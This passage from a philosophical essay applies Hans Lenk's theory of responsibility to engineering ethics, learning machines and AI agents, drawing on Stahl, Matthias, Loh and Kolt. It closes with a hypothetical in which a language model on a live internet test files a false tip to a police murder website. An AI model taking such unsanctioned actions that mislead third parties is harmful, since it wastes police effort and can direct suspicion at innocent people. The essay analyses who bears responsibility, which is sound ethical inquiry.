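By these rules Lund should have refused his consent. His duty to the crew outranked his duty as a manager, and he could not leave the responsibility to the firm. The same would apply to a programmer whose employer tells her to deliver a dosing program without testing it. Lenk warns in the 2020 chapter that individuals must not use corporate responsibility as an excuse, and recalls the concentration-camp guards who claimed to have been mere cogs or to have acted under orders.

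The rule about safety comes from a German technical standard, which gives safety requirements precedence over economic considerations "in case of doubt". Lenk and Maring show what happens without such a rule by reproducing Ford's calculation for its Pinto car. Ford estimated that a safety improvement would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 injuries and the loss of 2,100 cars. It valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a car at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. The improvement would have cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks, so by this calculation it was not worth making. Lenk and Maring condemn the calculation because it ignores people's right to life. They add that it was also bad business, since Ford had greatly underestimated the number of accidents.

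The rule forbids Ford's reasoning but does not specify how much safety is enough. Lenk and Maring write that professionals should avoid disasters as far as possible "at a reasonable cost", which allows economic considerations again. A hospital could test a dosing program for another year and still not remove every risk. Under the rule, the hospital must not skip a necessary test to save money, but someone still has to judge which tests are necessary.

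A ranking also does not protect those who follow it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch put safety first, as the rules require, and their firm transferred them. Lenk and Maring collected about 450 professional codes of ethics and similar documents, most of them American, and found that the codes focused too much on self-employed engineers and top managers, although most German engineers are neither. They describe a social trap in which people who keep to a code often suffer for it, while those who break it can profit, especially if nobody notices. They therefore want codes to have some legal force, and they want legal support for employees who come under pressure for acting ethically.

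## Robots and learning machines: Lenk's later remarks and the case against him

In 2003 Lenk returned to his 1989 question and extended it to robots in *Können Informations- und Robotersysteme verantwortlich sein?* ("Can information and robot systems be responsible?"). The bibliography in the yearbook that Mieg and colleagues edited lists it as a 26-page essay in a volume on ethics and telemedicine. In 1989 he had asked whether such systems could be *morally* responsible, but he left "morally" out of the new title. Perhaps he wanted to cover legal responsibility and liability as well, but his answer is not clear from the title.

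His other late remarks bear on robots only indirectly. In his 2020 chapter, he illustrated the responsibility of scientists with the atomic bomb, poison gas and experiments on people. He also wrote there that freedom of action and responsibility depend on each other, and that taking on responsibility is part of human dignity for anyone who is free and has some power to act. So he still held the premise that can be used to argue that machines cannot be responsible.

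The machines had changed in the meantime. Specialists and programmers wrote the rules of a 1980s expert system. A learning machine adjusts itself to examples, or to rewards for success, and nobody writes down the rules it then follows. Some of the objections to Lenk apply to both kinds of machine, but others are much stronger when applied to learning machines.

### Could a machine become a moral agent?

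Stahl counted Lenk among those who deny that machines can be responsible, but Stahl's own conclusion in 2004 was more cautious. He thought that moral agency for computers was not in sight, but he knew of no reason in principle why it should never come. He noted that engineers often want machines to be autonomous. The Pathfinder robot on Mars, for example, had to find its own way because nobody could steer it from Earth in real time. Stahl also mentioned the objection that people might use a machine's moral status to evade their own responsibility, a worry Lenk shared.

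To avoid the dispute over what a moral agent is, Stahl turned to a test that Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, an observer exchanges written messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Allen and colleagues' version restricts the conversation to morality, and the machine counts as a moral agent if observers cannot identify it more often than by chance.

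Stahl expected computers to fail because they process data without understanding what the data mean. He gave the example of someone pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. To judge the act, an observer has to know whether a reckless skater was coming, whether she had asked to be pushed, or whether the aim was to have a lorry hit her. Any situation contains endless further facts, and no algorithm determines in advance which matter. People learn which facts matter by growing up among other people. Stahl thought a machine would have to go through something similar, for which it would need a body, emotions and the ability to learn.

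This forecast has not held up well. Stahl conceded that a computer able to pass Turing's test could probably pass the moral version too. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. A current language model can also point out that it matters whether there was a skater or a lorry, though it learned this mostly from text, without a body or a childhood.

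Lenk would not have to accept the test, because it measures how well a machine talks about morality, and a swindler can talk well about honesty. But language models make the case against machine responsibility harder to argue than expert systems did. A dosing program contained nothing that corresponded to owing a patient anything, whereas a language model can explain what a doctor owes her patient, admit a mistake and suggest how to avoid it next time. It learned from an enormous number of human explanations and apologies, so it could produce such sentences whether or not anything in it amounts to accepting a duty.

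Lenk wanted the criteria for responsibility to be checkable. For a language model, the check would have to cover its actions as well as its words. One could test whether it keeps to a duty it claims to accept when doing so makes its task harder, and when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Failure would count against the model, but success would be harder to interpret because thorough training might produce the same behaviour. People also have little more than behaviour to go on, though, when they grant each other moral responsibility.

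The ability to act otherwise has also become a less convenient criterion. Unlike a dosing program, a language model often answers the same question differently each time, because the software selects its words partly at random. This randomness doesn't make the model free, just as rolling dice wouldn't make a doctor freer. But it does mean that the case against machine responsibility has to rest on machines' inability to recognise and accept duties rather than on their predictability.

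### Responsibility because it is useful

In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Stahl did not cite Lenk, but he too began from the idea that responsibility is something people ascribe to one another. In his view, they do so to bring about a socially desirable state of affairs, usually through rewards and punishments, and the main moral value of punishment is that it deters. He treated the usual conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge and freedom, as means to this end, because a threat only works on someone who can foresee the punishment and mind it. If ascribing responsibility to a computer had good effects without these conditions, they would not be needed.

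Stahl saw that computers are not responsible merely because it would be useful if they were. He therefore proposed a weaker concept, "quasi-responsibility", modelled on the "quasi-agency" that the philosopher Paul Ricoeur ascribed to nations. People who call a computer quasi-responsible attach sanctions to it and leave open whether it is a person. They can say that it decides, in a sense sufficient for that purpose. For example, a driver should stop at a red light just as she would for a policeman, regardless of what goes on inside the light.

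Stahl's main example is the planning software of a multinational company, which collects data, models markets and structures decisions that may put people out of work. Centuries of working time have gone into it, and hardly anyone can trace a particular result to a particular programmer. If the software were quasi-responsible for a bad result, people might stop using it, or a court might forbid its use, which Stahl compared to a death sentence. He granted that the consequences would eventually fall on managers, shareholders, users and the vendor, and insisted that quasi-responsibility must not excuse them.

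Stahl added that human beings seldom meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Someone who drives to work contributes to global warming but knows little about the effect of her trips and cannot stop the warming alone. If we hold her responsible anyway, it seems unfair to insist that computers meet the conditions.

One can reconstruct a reply to Stahl from Lenk's general theory, though Lenk is not known to have made it himself. The driver has little opportunity to affect the climate, but she can understand the complaint against her and drive less. Lenk would give her a small share of co-responsibility, in proportion to her influence. The planning software of 2006 lacked the capacity to understand the complaint, however much influence it had.

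Lenk could also deny that agreement is enough. Stahl holds that computers can be subjects of quasi-responsibility if everyone involved agrees to treat them that way. This is plausible for liability, which lawmakers can attach to almost anything. Until 1846, English law allowed a jury to declare forfeit a cart or locomotive that had killed someone, and in practice the owner paid its value. The rule may have made railway companies more careful, but nobody had to think the locomotive was guilty. For Lenk, moral responsibility has to be defensible before humanity as an ideal court. Agreement among the parties cannot make the accused guilty if it could neither have acted otherwise nor answer for itself.

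Stahl's own account gives Lenk some support here. Stahl derived responsibility from answering, and wrote that whoever has to answer must at least be able to understand the person demanding the answer. Quasi-responsibility still involves sanctions but no longer requires an answer. This is close to liability, and calling it liability would be clearer because nobody would then suppose that the moral question had been settled.

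The practical advantage that Stahl hoped for is real. After two crashes, an aviation authority may ground a type of aircraft before anyone knows whose mistake caused them, and it would be foolish to wait. But grounding the aircraft doesn't require ascribing any kind of responsibility to it, and neither does banning a piece of software.

Learning machines strengthen Stahl's case in one respect. He had written that nobody can punish a computer, because it lacks fear. Engineers can now penalise unwanted behaviour during training, and the machine usually shows less of it afterwards, so something like a sanction does work on it directly. But Lenk's example of children shows that being open to correction is not enough for moral responsibility, though it may be necessary. A four-year-old and a dog can both learn from a scolding, yet adults hold neither fully responsible.

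### The responsibility gap

Stahl used the example of a military computer that makes a mistake to show how hard it is to find a human culprit. The government, the user, the programmer and the vendor may all have contributed, and perhaps none of them knew what would happen. Andreas Matthias had described a particularly hard version of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unjust to blame them, and the machine is not a proper object of blame either, so nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for the harm.

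In his 2020 chapter, Lenk described a dispute about scientists that has much the same form. The biochemist Ernst Chain held that nobody could blame scientists for the later uses of their discoveries, since that would mean expecting them to know the results of their research before they began. The philosopher Andrew Belsey replied that one cannot demand correct predictions, but in dangerous fields one can demand an estimate of what is likely. Lenk's position was nearer to Belsey's, but when a physicist from his university called on scientists to point out all conceivable consequences of their work, Lenk remarked that nobody could do that.

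Applied to Matthias's argument, this means that not knowing the particular error in advance is not always an excuse. Someone who releases a learning machine may not know which mistakes it will make but still know that it will make some. She can restrict its access, monitor what it does, and keep a way to stop it. If she does none of this, she is responsible for the omission, and the machine's unpredictability makes the omission worse.

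Machines will still sometimes cause harm even though everyone took reasonable care, just as a well-tested medicine can have an unexpected side effect. But if learning machines take over a great deal of work, such cases could become common, and a society may find thousands of blameless injuries harder to accept than a few. Under Lenk's theory, the injured can be compensated through liability, but nobody is held guilty, and probably nobody should be.

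Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that the term "responsibility gap" had come to cover several different problems. Besides the lack of anyone to blame, people may be unable to explain to others what they did with a machine's help, officials may be unable to explain their decisions to the public, and engineers may not feel obliged to prevent harm. Lenk's distinction between types of responsibility supports separating these problems. A doctor who cannot say why a program recommended an operation has a problem even if the operation succeeds and there is nothing to blame her for.

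Janina Loh's *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) is closer to Lenk in method. Loh also analyses responsibility as a relation with several places, and she asks which abilities its bearer needs, such as communicating, acting with some autonomy and judging. A being can have these abilities to different degrees, so her approach allows for intermediate cases, which Lenk's division between moral beings and everything else does not. For situations with no obvious single bearer, she uses Christian Neuhäuser's idea of a responsibility network, in which the same party can fill several places at once. The owner of a self-driving car, for instance, is owed a safe vehicle by the manufacturer and owes other road users proper maintenance.

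A network of this kind makes it unnecessary to search for one culprit. But if it only lists the people involved, each can blame the others. Lenk's formula that responsibility grows with power, influence and knowledge would help determine who has to act first. In the example, the manufacturer can correct a fault in every car it has sold, so it bears more responsibility for the driving software than any owner.

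Recent work on AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, often starts from the relation between an employer and a human agent. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses the law and economics of agency to describe what can go wrong. An agent has discretion, may know things that the person it acts for does not, and may not be loyal. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that they will work well on software that acts very fast, at large scale, and for reasons people cannot readily interpret. He calls for new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activity visible and settle who is liable for it. His proposals do not depend on whether an AI agent can be guilty, and Lenk could have accepted them. They also add detail that Lenk's demand for prevention lacked, because people need to see what agents are doing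 in order to prevent harm.

### A false tip to the police

Suppose a language model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders while its developer was testing it on the live internet. The police discarded the tip as spam. The developer took two months to notice and tell the police, and then suspended internet access for its tests.

The following application of Lenk's types of responsibility to this hypothetical case is not his own. How much each employee was to blame would depend on what they knew.

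The model's output caused the tip, so it is true to say that the model sent it. But causal action responsibility, in Lenk's sense, belongs to the people who set up the test and let the model reach a live police website, and it covers their omissions as well as their actions. They may not have foreseen this particular action, but developers run such tests because they do not know exactly what a model will do, so they can hardly plead that its behaviour was unpredictable. Matthias's argument is weak here, though it would be stronger for a customer who used a thoroughly tested agent for an ordinary errand.

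Role responsibility also covers what happened afterwards. Somebody at the company had, or ought to have had, the task of checking what the model did on the internet and telling those affected. The false statement was left with a murder inquiry for two months, which is a long time. Even if nobody could have predicted the tip, somebody could have looked at the records sooner, so there is no responsibility gap for the delay.

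Universal moral responsibility arises because the test affected people who had no part in it. A false tip can waste detectives' time, raise a family's hopes or direct suspicion at an innocent person. If the police discarded the tip before any of this happened, that was partly luck. In his 2020 chapter, Lenk wrote that scientists cannot fall back on the internal rules of good research when an experiment directly affects people, and he expressly included field experiments. A test on the open internet can become a field experiment without anyone planning it. The testers then have a responsibility to the strangers it affects, as well as a duty to give their employer accurate results.

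Liability would be simple if the police claimed the cost of handling the tip, since the company could pay without proof of guilt. Criminal responsibility is more doubtful, because offences of false reporting generally require a person who knows that the report is false, and there may have been no such person.

The company also bears corporate responsibility. It could acknowledge what had happened and change its procedures through people with the authority to act for it. Those who decided how to run the tests are still personally responsible. The most senior of them bear more responsibility than an engineer who only started the run, because they had the power to cut off internet access beforehand.

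It is hard to say what blaming the model would add. The company could suspend its internet access, the kind of measure Stahl had in mind for a quasi-responsible computer, without deciding whether the model was responsible for anything. Stahl also left open whether the hardware or the software would bear the responsibility. A similar question arises for a language model, because many copies can run at once and each normally has no record of what the others did. If the police later asked the model for an explanation, it would reply fluently, but it would have information about the tip only if somebody had shown it the record. It might also apologise, but its position would be much like that of a stranger who had read the file.
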